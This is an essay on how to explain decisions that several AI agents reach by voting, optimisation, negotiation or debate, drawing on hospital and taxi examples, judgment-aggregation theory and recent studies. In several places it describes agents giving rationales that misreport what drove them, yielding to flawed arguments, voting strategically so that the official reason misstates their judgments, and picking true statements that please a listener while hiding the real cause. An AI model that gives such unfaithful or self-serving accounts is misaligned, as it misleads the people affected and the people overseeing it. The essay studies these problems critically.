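# Explaining decisions that AI agents reach together by negotiation and coordination

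## How AI agents decide together, and what it means to explain the result

In computer science, an agent is a software system that chooses its own actions or messages, often on behalf of a person or an organisation, called its principal. Agents that have to settle on one outcome can vote, search for the outcome with the lowest total cost, trade offers or talk the matter through. The outcome is a joint decision, and it often binds people who took no part in it. If one of them asks why it came out as it did, any reply she gets is an account.

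Two generations of agents are in use, and an investigator can inspect very different things in each. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the older generation as running on beliefs, goals and plans that programmers wrote out explicitly. A developer can trace such an agent's reasoning step by step through its stored facts and rules, such as "if rain is forecast, take an umbrella", but the agent fails on any question its rules do not cover. The newer generation is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a given text. The model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, where nobody can look up the rule that applied. An investigator therefore has to rely mostly on the instructions the agent received and the messages it wrote.

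Language-model agents already bargain for real people and companies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, mention that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that a single international competition produced 182,812 negotiations between AI agents. For their own study, they ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, each between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without going back to the employees for approval.

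An invented case is easier to take apart. A hospital has three agents, one for a ward, one for the pharmacy and one for the finance office, and they must decide whether to sign with a new supplier of ready-filled syringes or keep the present one. The new syringes would save the nurses some preparation. The pharmacy would have to check new labels and find more cold storage. Finance would pay less. Each agent puts the burden on its own office into points, where fewer is better:

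| Office | Sign with the new supplier | Keep the present supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Ward | 2 | 3 |
| Pharmacy | 4 | 1 |
| Finance | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 9 |

The agents sign. A pharmacist who now has to rearrange her cold room asks why.

### Four ways of reaching the decision

If the agents vote, each casts one ballot for the option that suits its office, and the ward and finance outvote the pharmacy by two to one. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on groups of language-model agents, along with three others: ranking the options, approving any number of them, and dividing up to 25 points among them. Anyone with the ballots and the counting rule can recount a vote, but this record doesn't include the agents' reasons. A plain ballot also doesn't show how strongly each agent prefers an option. The pharmacy stood to lose three points and the ward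 only one, yet their votes count equally. A points ballot would show some of that difference. An approval ballot may show almost none, because agents in the study often approved every option, and 59% of approval votes ended without a decision.

The agents could instead look for the outcome with the lowest total cost. The standard model for this is the distributed constraint optimisation problem, or DCOP. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) defines a DCOP by a set of agents, a set of variables that each belong to one agent, the values each variable may take, and a set of constraints. A constraint *f* is a table that gives a cost for every combination of values of the variables it covers; an infinite cost rules a combination out. An assignment σ gives every variable a value. Its total cost is F(σ) = Σ f(σ), summed over the constraints,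 and the agents look for the assignment with the lowest total. In the paper's example, three agents each choose 0 or 1, and each pair of agents shares one constraint. The best assignment is 1, 1, 0, with a total cost of 3, because each constraint adds a cost of 1.

Once the agents have decided, anyone with all the tables and the chosen assignment can check that no other assignment had a lower total, without knowing any step of the search. But each agent knows only the constraints that involve its own variables, so the first agent in the example cannot see the table that the second and third share. In the hospital, each agent would know only its own row, and someone would have to collect all three rows to compare the totals of 7 and 9.

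Exchanging offers is different again because the agents can change the terms as they go. Suppose the hospital needs the consent of all three offices. The pharmacy loses three points by signing and would refuse. Finance gains four, so it can offer to pay for a new refrigerator or a few hours of a technician's time. Any compensation worth between three and four points leaves both offices better off than under the present contract. Where they settle in that range depends on how patient each agent is and how well it bargains. The record consists of the offers, counter-offers, acceptance and final terms, but it may not contain the worst terms each side would have accepted.

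A record of the offers may also omit the strongest influence on the outcome. In Liang and Xu's experiments, two agents bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew what demand to expect. Each agent's instructions also included a number for its patience, meaning how much value it would lose with each round of delay. These numbers explained 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in how the agents split the gains. The model's maker also mattered. When both sides ran on the same model, buyers took on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Neither factor appears in the offers, so a person would also need the instructions and the name of the model to explain the result.

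The remaining method is deliberation, in which agents exchange free-text messages over several rounds and can revise their positions. Research papers often call it multi-agent debate. In the version that Kaesberg and colleagues call consensus, each agent writes a message and indicates whether it agrees with the previous one, and the discussion ends when agreement reaches a threshold (more than half of the agents, more than 66%, or all of them). Unlike the other methods, deliberation leaves a trail with many reasons in plain language. An agent's stated reasons for its own position are its rationale.

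A transcript of this sort may well be the most misleading of the four as material for an account, even though it looks ideal. The agents in these experiments could recall messages from at most the last two turns, so a full transcript includes arguments that an agent could no longer recall when it decided. Agents can also agree for poor reasons. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate structures on legal questions, distinguishes consensus, where agents must converge over the rounds, from voting, where each keeps its own line of reasoning until the count. It reports that when small models of about 8 billion weights were forced to reach consensus, they frequently adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was badly flawed. So if the pharmacy's agent ends by writing that the new supplier's delivery record convinced it, it may simply have given in.

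These procedures mix freely in practice. Kaesberg and colleagues' voting agents talked for three rounds before they voted, and the agents in *Project Deal* made their offers in chatty prose with no fixed protocol. The choice of procedure also affects the outcome. Kaesberg and colleagues kept the model (Llama 3 with 8 billion weights) and the tasks constant and changed only the decision rule. On long murder mysteries, the groups named the right answer 54.8% of the time when they voted and 28.4% when they had to reach consensus. On hard subject-matter questions, consensus did better, at 36.0% against 31.1% for voting. The direction of these gaps may not hold for other models, since this one is small and old and *L-MAD* finds consensus generally ahead once models pass about 30 billion weights. Still, a different rule could have reversed the hospital's decision, so an explanation of that decision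 is incomplete without the rule.

### Cause, justification and record

When the pharmacist asks why the agents signed, the question could call for a causal explanation or a justification. A causal explanation identifies the inputs, messages, settings and rules that led the agents to sign. A justification gives reasons why the decision is acceptable, whether or not anyone acted on those reasons. "The agents signed because finance's agent warned that a discount would expire at midnight" is a causal explanation, whether or not it is true. "Signing puts the smallest total burden on the three offices" is a justification, and whether it holds depends only on the figures in the table, regardless of what happened between the agents.

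The record is separate from both. It consists of the stored messages, votes, offers and tool results (what came back when an agent looked something up), and people can check accounts against it. An account or a rationale is faithful if it reports the factors that drove the decision. If finance's agent writes that it favours the new supplier for its punctual deliveries, but the record shows that it opened only the price list, people have reason to suspect that the rationale is not faithful. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, recommend this comparison. They call the reasoning that agents write down "necessary but insufficient" for an explanation, because it is the agent's own report and can differ from what drove its behaviour, especially where tool results or stored memories largely determine the next step. They propose linking each stated intention to the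 action, tool output and change of state that followed, and flagging every mismatch between what the agent announced and what it did.

An explanation can match the transcript and still not be faithful to what caused the result. In *Project Deal*, a folding bicycle in need of repair sold for $65 in one version of the market and for $38 in another, with the same human buyer and seller. In the published messages from the $65 sale, the buyer's agent points to the condition of the tyres and a latch, offers $55, and accepts when the seller's agent proposes to split the difference. An explanation based on these messages would match the record, but it would leave out that the seller's agent ran on a stronger Claude model in the $65 sale than in the $38 sale, which the agents do not mention. The difference between two sales could be luck, but across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Anthropic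 estimates that the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller, in a market where the median price was $12. Comparing several runs revealed this cause, which a closer reading of one transcript would not have done. Separate experiments are needed to test how far transcripts of group discussions can be relied on to explain decisions.

People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation tells them why the agents reached this outcome and not that one. In the table, keeping the present supplier would have carried a penalty of nine points, two more than signing, mostly because of finance. Whether that answer is also a causal explanation depends on how the agents decided. If they minimised the total, the totals determined the decision. If they voted, the totals played no part, and the answer is only a justification that happens to agree with the result.

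The literature uses "explanation" and "justification" inconsistently. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) surveys mechanism design, the field that designs rules for turning private preferences into a collective outcome. In that field, a justification shows that a decision meets accepted norms such as fairness or efficiency, and it stays close to how the decision was made because designers build those norms into the rules. In machine learning research, an explanation describes how the model works, while a justification may defend the output without describing how the model produced it. The survey also gives an example of a justification that is correct but hard to accept. Three housemates share a rent of $3, and each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. One possible solution charges the first housemate the full $3 for her room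 and gives the others theirs for free. This is technically envy-free because nobody would prefer another's room at another's price. The first housemate gets no net value from her own room, but she would get none from the free rooms either.

### A log nobody can follow, and a reason nobody had

Two cases show why these notions should be kept distinct. In one, the hospital has stored everything and answers the pharmacist by giving her the complete log of 40,000 messages. At ten seconds a message, she would need about 111 hours to read it. The log quite possibly contains the cause of the decision, but it is questionable whether she has received an explanation.

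Finding the messages that mattered is a separate task from reading them, and perhaps a harder one. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error at one step may constrain the reasoning two steps later, affect the choice of a tool two steps after that, and lead to a visible failure only at the seventh step. Explaining each step separately does not explain the result. The hospital could have another language model summarise the log, and the pharmacist would probably welcome that, but someone would still have to check the summary against the log. According to Zhu and colleagues, however, few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning paths, intermediate states or the exchanges between agents.

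The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view of complete logs in a judgment of February 2025, described in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know how the assessment had worked. The court held that she had a right to an explanation, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to provide one. It added that a company still has a duty to explain when the operations are complex.

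In the opposite case, the pharmacist receives one clear paragraph: hospital policy prefers ready-filled syringes because drawing up drugs by hand invites dosing errors, and the new contract serves that policy. This is all true, and the policy is a good one, but the record shows that no agent mentioned it. Finance's agent warned that the discount would end at midnight, and the other two agents agreed within a round.

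The difference between a justification and a causal explanation hardly matters for deciding whether a sound contract should stand. The pharmacist needs a justification for that, even if its author thought of it a week later. But the difference matters for everything that depends on how the agents work. Next month another supplier may offer a discount that ends at midnight, on syringes that nurses must fill by hand, and a pharmacist who has only an account based on the policy would not know that the agents could sign again. Such an account also misdirects any challenge to the contract. If the pharmacist finds out that the midnight deadline was a bluff, that is a reason to reopen the matter under the causal explanation, although it is irrelevant to the justification.

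In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information that included a score showing very good credit standing, although the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy. The firm said it had obtained the better score through an "equal weighting" of her data. The Court of Justice of the European Union required an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", including how the actual profiling produced its result. It suggested that such an explanation could state how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result.

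The ruling concerns one company's processing of one person's data, and the right it interprets covers automated decisions about individuals. A hospital's contract for syringes would ordinarily fall outside that right, so for joint decisions by agents the judgment serves more as an argument than as a rule. It is a good argument for requiring an explanation to be both short enough to understand and true to the process. Each of the two hospital cases fails one of those requirements.

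Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, arrive at a similar division from the research side. Most earlier work, they observe, deals with one person who faces one system on one occasion. They redefine three common terms for settings with many agents:

- Transparency is the availability to an observer of relevant information about some object, such as an agent's behaviour.
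- Interpretability is the extent to which that information reduces the observer's uncertainty about the object or improves her predictions of it.
- An explanation is a communication that one party makes with the intention of rendering the object understandable to another. It is useful if it is truthful and if it improves the other's understanding in the sense just given.

By these definitions, the 40,000 messages are transparent to the pharmacist but barely interpretable. The paragraph about hospital policy is truthful, but it fails because it doesn't help her predict what the agents will do. Woodgate and colleagues propose measuring usefulness by comparing what an observer infers with the explanation to what she infers without it. This is better than asking whether people like an explanation, but it seems incomplete as a test of faithfulness. "They always sign when finance is in favour"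 might be true and predict the agents' behaviour very well without identifying what influenced the ward's agent.

The same authors sort the demands on an explanation along four dimensions. The epistemic dimension is whether the observer looks at the whole system or at one exchange within it, and whether she does so from inside or outside. The functional dimension covers the system's properties and decision mechanisms, which for the hospital means the voting rule, the models and their instructions. The temporal dimension is whether she asks about a past, present or future decision, and whether her understanding needs updating as the system changes. The social dimension is whether individuals or groups are involved, and whether they meet once or repeatedly. The pharmacist is outside the system and asks alone about a single past decision. A regulator who wants to know how the hospital's agents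 will treat suppliers over the coming year differs from her in nearly every respect, so an explanation that satisfies one of them may be useless to the other.

### When the person asking does not know the goal

Even if every message were short, honest and on file, a joint decision would still be hard to explain to someone who does not know what the other people involved want. When a system decides for several people whose wishes conflict, its goal depends on all of those wishes, so showing one person how the system works does not help her much. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, made this difficulty the starting point of a research programme they named xMASE, for explainable decisions in multi-agent environments. Explanation research had mostly dealt with opaque systems that pursue an agreed goal, such as classifying images correctly,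 where only the route to the answer is obscure. Kraus and colleagues note that their problem arises even when the decision comes from ordinary optimisation whose workings are fully visible.

Their example is a shared taxi. A system proposes that Bob ride with Alice. The trip will take 30 minutes and cost him $25, and he is annoyed that the taxi will drop Alice off first. The system could tell him that Alice's destination is on his route and adds only 5 minutes to his trip. It could point out that Alice pays $30, or that dropping him off first would add 15 minutes to her trip. It could reveal that she teaches at 8 a.m. and would be late if he were dropped off first. Or it could remind him that sharing saves him $10.

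All of these may be true, but they serve different purposes. The 5 minutes and the 15 minutes together form a contrastive explanation of the order of the stops. Citing Alice's higher fare appeals to fairness. Her class at 8 a.m. might be the actual cause, but it is also a fact about her life that Bob has no evident right to know. The $10 saving is a reason to share a taxi, but it doesn't affect who gets out first.

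A second example, about timetables, shows exactly how one person's result depends on another's constraints. Alice and Bob must each teach for 4 hours in the same classroom, never at the same time. Bob prefers the hours from 10 to 3, can manage 9 to 4, and cannot teach outside that. Alice prefers 10 to 2, can start at 8, and cannot teach after 2. The algorithm gives Alice 8 to 12 and Bob 12 to 4, so each works some hours they would rather avoid. If each teaches in one unbroken block, this is the only timetable that works, because if Bob went first he would finish at 1 at the earliest and Alice would have to teach until 5. This fully explains why Bob must stay until 4, but he cannot work it out from his own constraints, and the system cannot tell him without disclosing something about Alice's. Kraus and colleagues ask whether the system should give Bob this explanation if he and Alice are friends,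 and whether it should if both are new to the school, but they leave both questions open.

The loser of such a decision may not be able to get even practical advice for next time. A rejected loan applicant can learn what to change to do better, which is close to what the Court of Justice had in mind. Suryanarayana and colleagues hold that no comparable advice is available when the outcome combines many people's preferences. The hospital example illustrates a possible reason. If the agents minimise the total, the pharmacy could have kept the present supplier by reporting a burden of more than 6 points for signing instead of 4. That correctly identifies what would have changed the result, but the pharmacy's agent could only use it as advice by exaggerating the burden.

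Kraus and colleagues want an explanation to satisfy the user with regard to fairness, envy and privacy. They sketch a two-stage procedure. A system first generates candidate explanations from the features of the decision, the relevant preferences of others and notions such as fairness. It then uses a model of the particular user to predict which explanation will please her most, and picks that one. Machine learning is one way to carry out both stages. The open problems they list include dialogue with the user, long-term relationships, and the ethics of concealing some of the information.

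They assume that the system offers only true explanations. This rules out lies but does not ensure that the explanations are faithful, because a system can choose true statements for their effect on the listener and leave out the one that gives the cause. Bob may well be happy to get into the taxi after hearing about the $10, but he will still not know why Alice gets out first.

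## Whether a group of agents has one reason for what it decides

The obvious way to explain a joint decision is to ask each agent why it took its position and then put the replies together. The argument for doing this is short:

1. Each agent can explain its own position.
2. The positions, together with the rule for combining them, fix the outcome.
3. So the agents' explanations together explain the outcome.

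Premise 1 is doubtful for language-model agents, whose rationales may not be faithful, but suppose every agent accurately reports why it voted as it did. Premise 2 is true of any vote. In one sense the conclusion then follows, because anyone who knows those reasons and the counting rule can explain what caused the result. But the argument doesn't show that the hospital has a reason of its own, which is usually what a supplier wants when she asks why it turned her down. She could dispute such a reason and expect the hospital to apply it to the next supplier too.

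In *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues describe how a group can produce an outcome that none of its members intended. Operators in an organisation postpone a task, a manager follows a new procedure, and productivity falls, although each person acted on a local intention. Yan and colleagues also cite research on how people explain what groups do. People explain the behaviour of unrelated shoppers in a department store by circumstances, such as a sale, and the behaviour of friends shopping together by their shared wishes. Agents that talk for three rounds and announce one decision look more like the friends, so a listener will probably expect a shared reason whether or not there is one.

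### A majority for every premise and against the conclusion

Suppose the hospital gives its three agents a rule for the next contract: sign if the supplier meets the hospital's needs and the price is affordable, and otherwise decline. Each agent judges whether each condition is met and votes as the rule requires.

| Agent | Meets needs? | Affordable? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
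| Pharmacy | Yes | No | No |
| Finance | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent has applied the rule correctly, and the hospital declines by two votes to one. When the supplier asks why, the hospital can't say that her product fails to meet its needs, because two of the three agents judged that it did meet them. It can't blame the price either, because two of the three judged it affordable. Under the hospital's own rule, those two majority judgments should have led it to sign.

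This is the discursive dilemma, which List and Pettit (2002) developed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* from a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable only if a valid contract existed and he breached it. With the same pattern of votes as in the hospital, he wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on the two issues and derive the verdict from the results. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these points, so a majority accepts each point, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice. Even a unanimous decision can therefore lack a reason that the group as a whole accepts.

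If each of the hospital's agents answered both questions by tossing a fair coin, 6 of the 64 equally likely patterns of answers would produce the conflict, or about 9%. With a very large number of agents, the share would approach a quarter. Real agents that run on the same model will tend to make the same judgments, which should make the conflict rarer, while instructions to defend different offices should make it more common.

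List and Pettit proved that the trouble does not lie in majority voting alone. Their theorem covers any group of two or more members who judge at least two separate claims P and Q, the combined claim "P and Q", and its denial. Each member's judgments are complete (she accepts every claim or its denial), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts any claim on the list that follows logically from what she accepts). The theorem then sets three conditions for the procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

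- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) credits this result with founding judgment aggregation, the study of how groups can combine judgments on connected questions.

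The hospital's table is enough to prove the theorem for three agents. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of agents who accept a claim can matter, and claims with equal support must get equal treatment. Two agents accept that the supplier meets the needs, two accept that the price is affordable, and two accept that these are not both true. The group must therefore accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the supplier meets the needs and the price is affordable, since it has not accepted the denial of this. Deductive closure then requires it to accept that the supplier meets the needs, which is one of the claims it did not accept.

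The same problem can build up over months. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. The party could have a majority for each decision and still end up with an inconsistent programme. Agents that settle one question at a time for the same hospital face this problem too, and an explanation of only the latest decision would not reveal it.

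### What a single reason costs

The hospital could have its agents vote only on needs and price, then derive the decision from those votes and the rule. A majority votes yes on each, so the hospital signs, and it can give a reason that implies the decision and that majorities accepted. List and Pettit call this the premise-driven approach. It gives up systematicity, since the group no longer decides whether to sign by counting votes on that question. But the hospital then signs a contract that two of its three agents would have refused. In the employees' case, the group would give up its pay rise even though every member opposed doing so.

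Somebody also has to decide which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit see no independent criterion for choosing them. One person may settle suitability and price first and derive the decision from them, while another may be surer that the hospital shouldn't sign and infer that either the product or the price must be wrong.

Strategic voting can also make the official reason unfaithful. If the pharmacy's agent can see that its vote on price won't stop the contract, it has a motive to vote that the supplier also fails to meet the hospital's needs. That vote would remove the majority on needs, and the hospital would decline the contract. The official reason would be that the product was unsuitable, which only finance's agent believes. This explanation would be coherent and match the recorded votes, but it would misreport what the agents judged.

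The other ways out have their own costs:

- The group can adopt the judgments of one agent, which gives up anonymity. Its reason is then that agent's reason.
- It can accept only claims with very strong support. With three questions, List and Pettit's threshold is more than two thirds, which for three agents means all of them. The hospital's agents are unanimous on nothing, so the group would have no view at all.
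- It can try to bring the members' judgments closer together. If an odd number of agents can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side, the majority's judgments will be exactly those of the agent in the middle. The group then has a reason that at least one agent actually holds.

Deliberation might produce that kind of line-up. List and Pettit leave open whether discussion has this effect on people. Language-model agents sometimes yield without being persuaded, so a transcript in which they converge is weak evidence of such a line-up.

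But the rejected supplier may not need a single reason. If she lowers her price enough, the pharmacy's agent will vote to sign, and if she improves the product, finance's agent will. Either change would give her two votes out of three. She can work this out from the table of separate judgments and the voting rule, and knowing it is more useful to her than a single official reason would be. However, she needs to see the table, and an organisation that prefers to present a single position may not want to show it.

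### One deal, several reasons

People often settle matters without a shared reason, and some legal theorists think this is good. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it but not on the deeper principle. For example, some people may support a law to protect endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure species might one day yield a medicine.

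One of his examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, which had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but there was no evidence linking small differences in punishment to prevention. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

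A prisoner who asks why the guideline for his crime is four years can therefore be told truthfully that four years was about typical, but not why he deserves four years, because the commission never agreed on that. The hospital can report even less about its vote, because the two agents that voted against the supplier shared no reason at any level, while the commissioners shared a narrow reason and disagreed only about what justified it.

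Trades across issues produce a similar gap in another way. Suppose the hospital's agents consider evening deliveries and an automatic drug cabinet. The points this time are gains, so more is better:

| Proposal | Ward | Pharmacy | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening deliveries | +5 | −2 | −2 |
| Drug cabinet | −2 | +5 | −2 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 | −4 |

Each proposal would lose by two votes to one if the agents voted on it alone, but the package passes by two to one. If a porter asks why he now has to work evenings, the true answer is that the pharmacy accepted evening deliveries in return for the cabinet. The merits of evening deliveries are a poor answer, since two of the three agents expected to lose from them. The package has a good explanation, but an answer about only one part of it leaves that explanation out.

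The case that this is harmless rests on the purpose of agreements. Sunstein gives seven arguments, and several also apply to agents that act for people. An agreement on particulars lets people who disagree deeply get on with their work, and it spares them from attacking one another's basic commitments unnecessarily. It leaves room for views to change. The losers also give up less, since they "lose a decision, but not the world", and their own theory may prevail another time. His argument from limited time is weaker here, because agents can easily discuss principles for hours.

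Sunstein concedes that such agreements may be unjust, and that people usually look for more general principles to expose bias, confusion or inconsistency. The Sentencing Commission may have carried over any ignorance or prejudice in the earlier sentences. The problem is greater for someone outside the group. The porter can't predict what the agents will do next from a trade that depended on what they happened to be negotiating over that day, and he can't challenge their principle because they didn't adopt one.

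On balance, the lack of a common reason seems acceptable as long as the explanation admits it. "One agent found you too expensive and another found you unsuitable" is a decent explanation. Rewording it as "the hospital found that you did not meet its requirements" is a problem because it sounds as if the group made that finding.

### Agreement on the answer with less in common in the reasons

Agents that deliberate can read each other's reasons and adopt the good ones, but they may still agree on an answer for different reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether medical agents that agree on an answer also agree on why. In its opening example, three agents correctly recommend atropine for a patient with a slow heartbeat, but they give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works. Anyone who wrote up their agreement as one explanation would have to discard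 at least two of those accounts.

Their measure, Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment or CARA, looks only at agents that chose the majority answer, and only when there are at least two of them. It works as follows:

1. A program splits each agent's rationale into steps.
2. For every pair of steps from two different agents, a language model trained to detect contradictions estimates whether they conflict. If the probability is above 0.7, the pair scores −1.
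3. Otherwise the pair's score is the similarity of the two texts. Another model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
4. Each step keeps only the score of its best match in the other agent's rationale. The program averages these scores in both directions and over all pairs of agents, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

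Wang and Yang also report the similarity on its own and the share of best-matched steps that contradict each other. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which follows the US medical licensing exam, and 499 from MedThink-Bench, which covers ten medical domains and offers more answer options. Three copies of Qwen 2.5 (72 billion weights) answered each question separately, read one another's answers and answered again. In a second version, described below, the agents had to follow a stricter format.

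| Protocol and stage | MedQA similarity | MedQA contradictions | MedThink similarity | MedThink contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before debate | 0.801 | 10.4% | 0.801 | 14.4% |
| Standard, after debate | 0.787 | 3.5% | 0.769 | 5.4% |
| Stricter format, before debate | 0.835 | 11.7% | 0.836 | 13.7% |
| Stricter format, after debate | 0.912 | 9.8% | 0.914 | 12.7% |

In the standard debate, contradictions fell by about two thirds, but similarity fell as well. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion, since the drop in contradictions alone looks like progress towards a common view. They interpret it as agents dropping the statements that others dispute and putting nothing shared in their place. The debate didn't noticeably change accuracy on either dataset.

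The size of the effect varies widely. Wang and Yang express it as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Alignment was lower after a debate than after a vote without debate, by 0.08 on MedQA (indistinguishable from zero) and 0.30 on MedThink. On 100 MedThink questions with the model Llama 3.3, it was lower by 1.32.

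The contradiction figures also have a serious gap because they exclude questions on which no two agents agreed on an answer. These made up 15.2% of the MedQA questions and 14.2% of the MedThink questions after the standard debate, up from 0.4% and 5.6% before it. The excluded questions are probably the harder ones. When Wang and Yang assumed that every matched step in them was a contradiction, the worst case, the debating agents contradicted each other more often than agents that had simply voted (18.2% against 10.8% on MedQA). The exclusions may therefore account for part of the debating agents' apparent consistency.

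Wang and Yang say that the lower overall alignment still holds under the same check, but the check can't show that, because it gives the missing questions a very low alignment score, which can only lower the debate's average further. Testing the claim would require assuming that the missing questions had high alignment. A better defence is that hard questions would probably have scored low, in which case excluding them makes the decline look smaller than it is.

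It is also unclear how much a drop in text similarity matters. Three medically trained raters judged 50 pairs of rationales from agents that had agreed. The third of the pairs with the lowest alignment scores still averaged 4.00 out of 5, where 4 means the same core reasoning and key facts, so the atropine example is not typical. The loss of reasoning steps is more worrying. Agents that voted separately covered 88.8% of the steps experts had written for the MedThink questions between them, while agents that had debated covered 80.2%. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes a similar loss in discussions of everyday moral cases, where agents may reach a coherent shared conclusion after the facts needed for it have weakened. If this is common, an account that draws only on the final round will leave out some of the best reasons for the decision.

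### Making agents name their grounds

Wang and Yang's remedy is the stricter format in the table, which they call the Grounded Debate Protocol. It changes only the agents' instructions. Each reasoning step must contain a claim that could turn out false and a ground for it, meaning a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the debate, each agent must also agree with, disagree with or extend the others' claims, and it must back any disagreement with a ground of its own. An agent may change its answer only if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning or sees a more compelling ground.

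In one illustration, a patient has a fasting blood glucose of 140 mg/dL on two occasions. Under standard debate, the agents say that the clinical picture supports the drug metformin and that they agree with each other. Under the stricter protocol, one agent cites the diagnostic threshold (at least 126 mg/dL on two occasions) and the other cites the guideline that recommends metformin first. Both groups give the right answer, but a doctor could look up only the second group's reasons.

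Alignment after debate was much higher than with the standard protocol, with effect sizes of 1.43 on MedQA, 1.62 on MedThink, and 1.99 on MedThink with Llama. The share of questions on which no two agents agreed fell to 0.4%. On MedQA, the claims-and-grounds format had an effect of 0.62 before debate, and the debate with stances added 1.51. The agents' messages grew by about 9%.

Some of this gain must come from the format, because an agent that has to respond to another's claims will repeat their wording, which raises text similarity whether or not the two agents share a reason. Wang and Yang removed the labels "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the text and lost only 6 to 10% of the effect, but the repeated wording remained. The improvement over standard debate was much smaller (0.32) when measured against the experts' reasoning, and the agents covered 85.6% of the experts' steps, still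 less than agents that voted without debate. Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower than with plain voting on both datasets and 6 points lower with Llama, although none of these differences was statistically significant.

The best argument for the stricter protocol may be that it leaves more contradictions visible. After debate, 9.8% of matched steps on MedQA contradicted each other, against 3.5% with the standard protocol. Wang and Yang also examined the 50 least aligned cases with correct answers under each protocol. On MedQA, agents relied on contradictory premises in 12 of these cases under the stricter protocol and in 2 under the standard one. Someone who has to explain a decision is better off knowing about such conflicts. The experiment shows that agents' accounts can become easier to check, but it doesn't test whether the grounds they name are what led them to their answers.

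### When different reasons are a warning

Differences between rationales can also tell an organisation which decisions need a second look. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, applied this idea to content moderation. Five agents on the same model judged whether to keep or remove a comment, each with instructions to stress a different concern, such as harm, free expression or the law. Wawer and Chudziak sorted 600 comments by whether the agents gave similar reasons and whether they reached the same decision, and compared the groups with how much human raters had disagreed about the same comments:

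| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Comments | Human disagreement (0 to 1) | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 118 | 0.351 | Decide automatically and keep the different explanations |
| Similar | Same | 24 | 0.638 | Decide automatically |
| Different | Different | 382 | 0.751 | Look for more context |
| Similar | Different | 76 | 0.782 | Pass to a person |

People disagreed least about comments on which the agents reached the same decision for different reasons. This supports the view that a decision is more robust when several independent arguments lead to it, and it is a reason to keep all the explanations instead of merging them. The proposal to automate cases where agents reach the same decision for similar reasons looks less safe, because people disagreed far more about those comments, although there were only 24.

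Wawer and Chudziak are mainly interested in agents that reason alike but decide differently, which they take as a sign of a conflict over values. The gap between 0.782 and 0.751 is too small to support a strong conclusion. In a larger test on 1,000 comments, reported in *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), the four-way sorting had a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement, compared with 0.38 for a score that used only the differences between rationales. They also caution that similar text doesn't reveal an agent's underlying reasoning, and that disagreement among agents may reflect their instructions more than any human conflict of values.

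For questions with a correct answer, it is useful to know whether the majority is right. In *DiscoUQ*, Jiang (2026) had five agents answer 2,750 such questions. Whenever they disagreed, a language model rated features of the disagreement, including how much evidence the two sides shared, how strong the minority's argument was, and whether their reasoning diverged early or only at the conclusion. A simple statistical model used these ratings and the vote to predict whether the majority was right. Given one correct and one incorrect majority, it ranked the correct one higher 80.2% of the time on average, against 77.0% for the vote count alone. The gain is modest, but it means that two votes of three to two can deserve different levels of trust, which someone given only the count could not tell.

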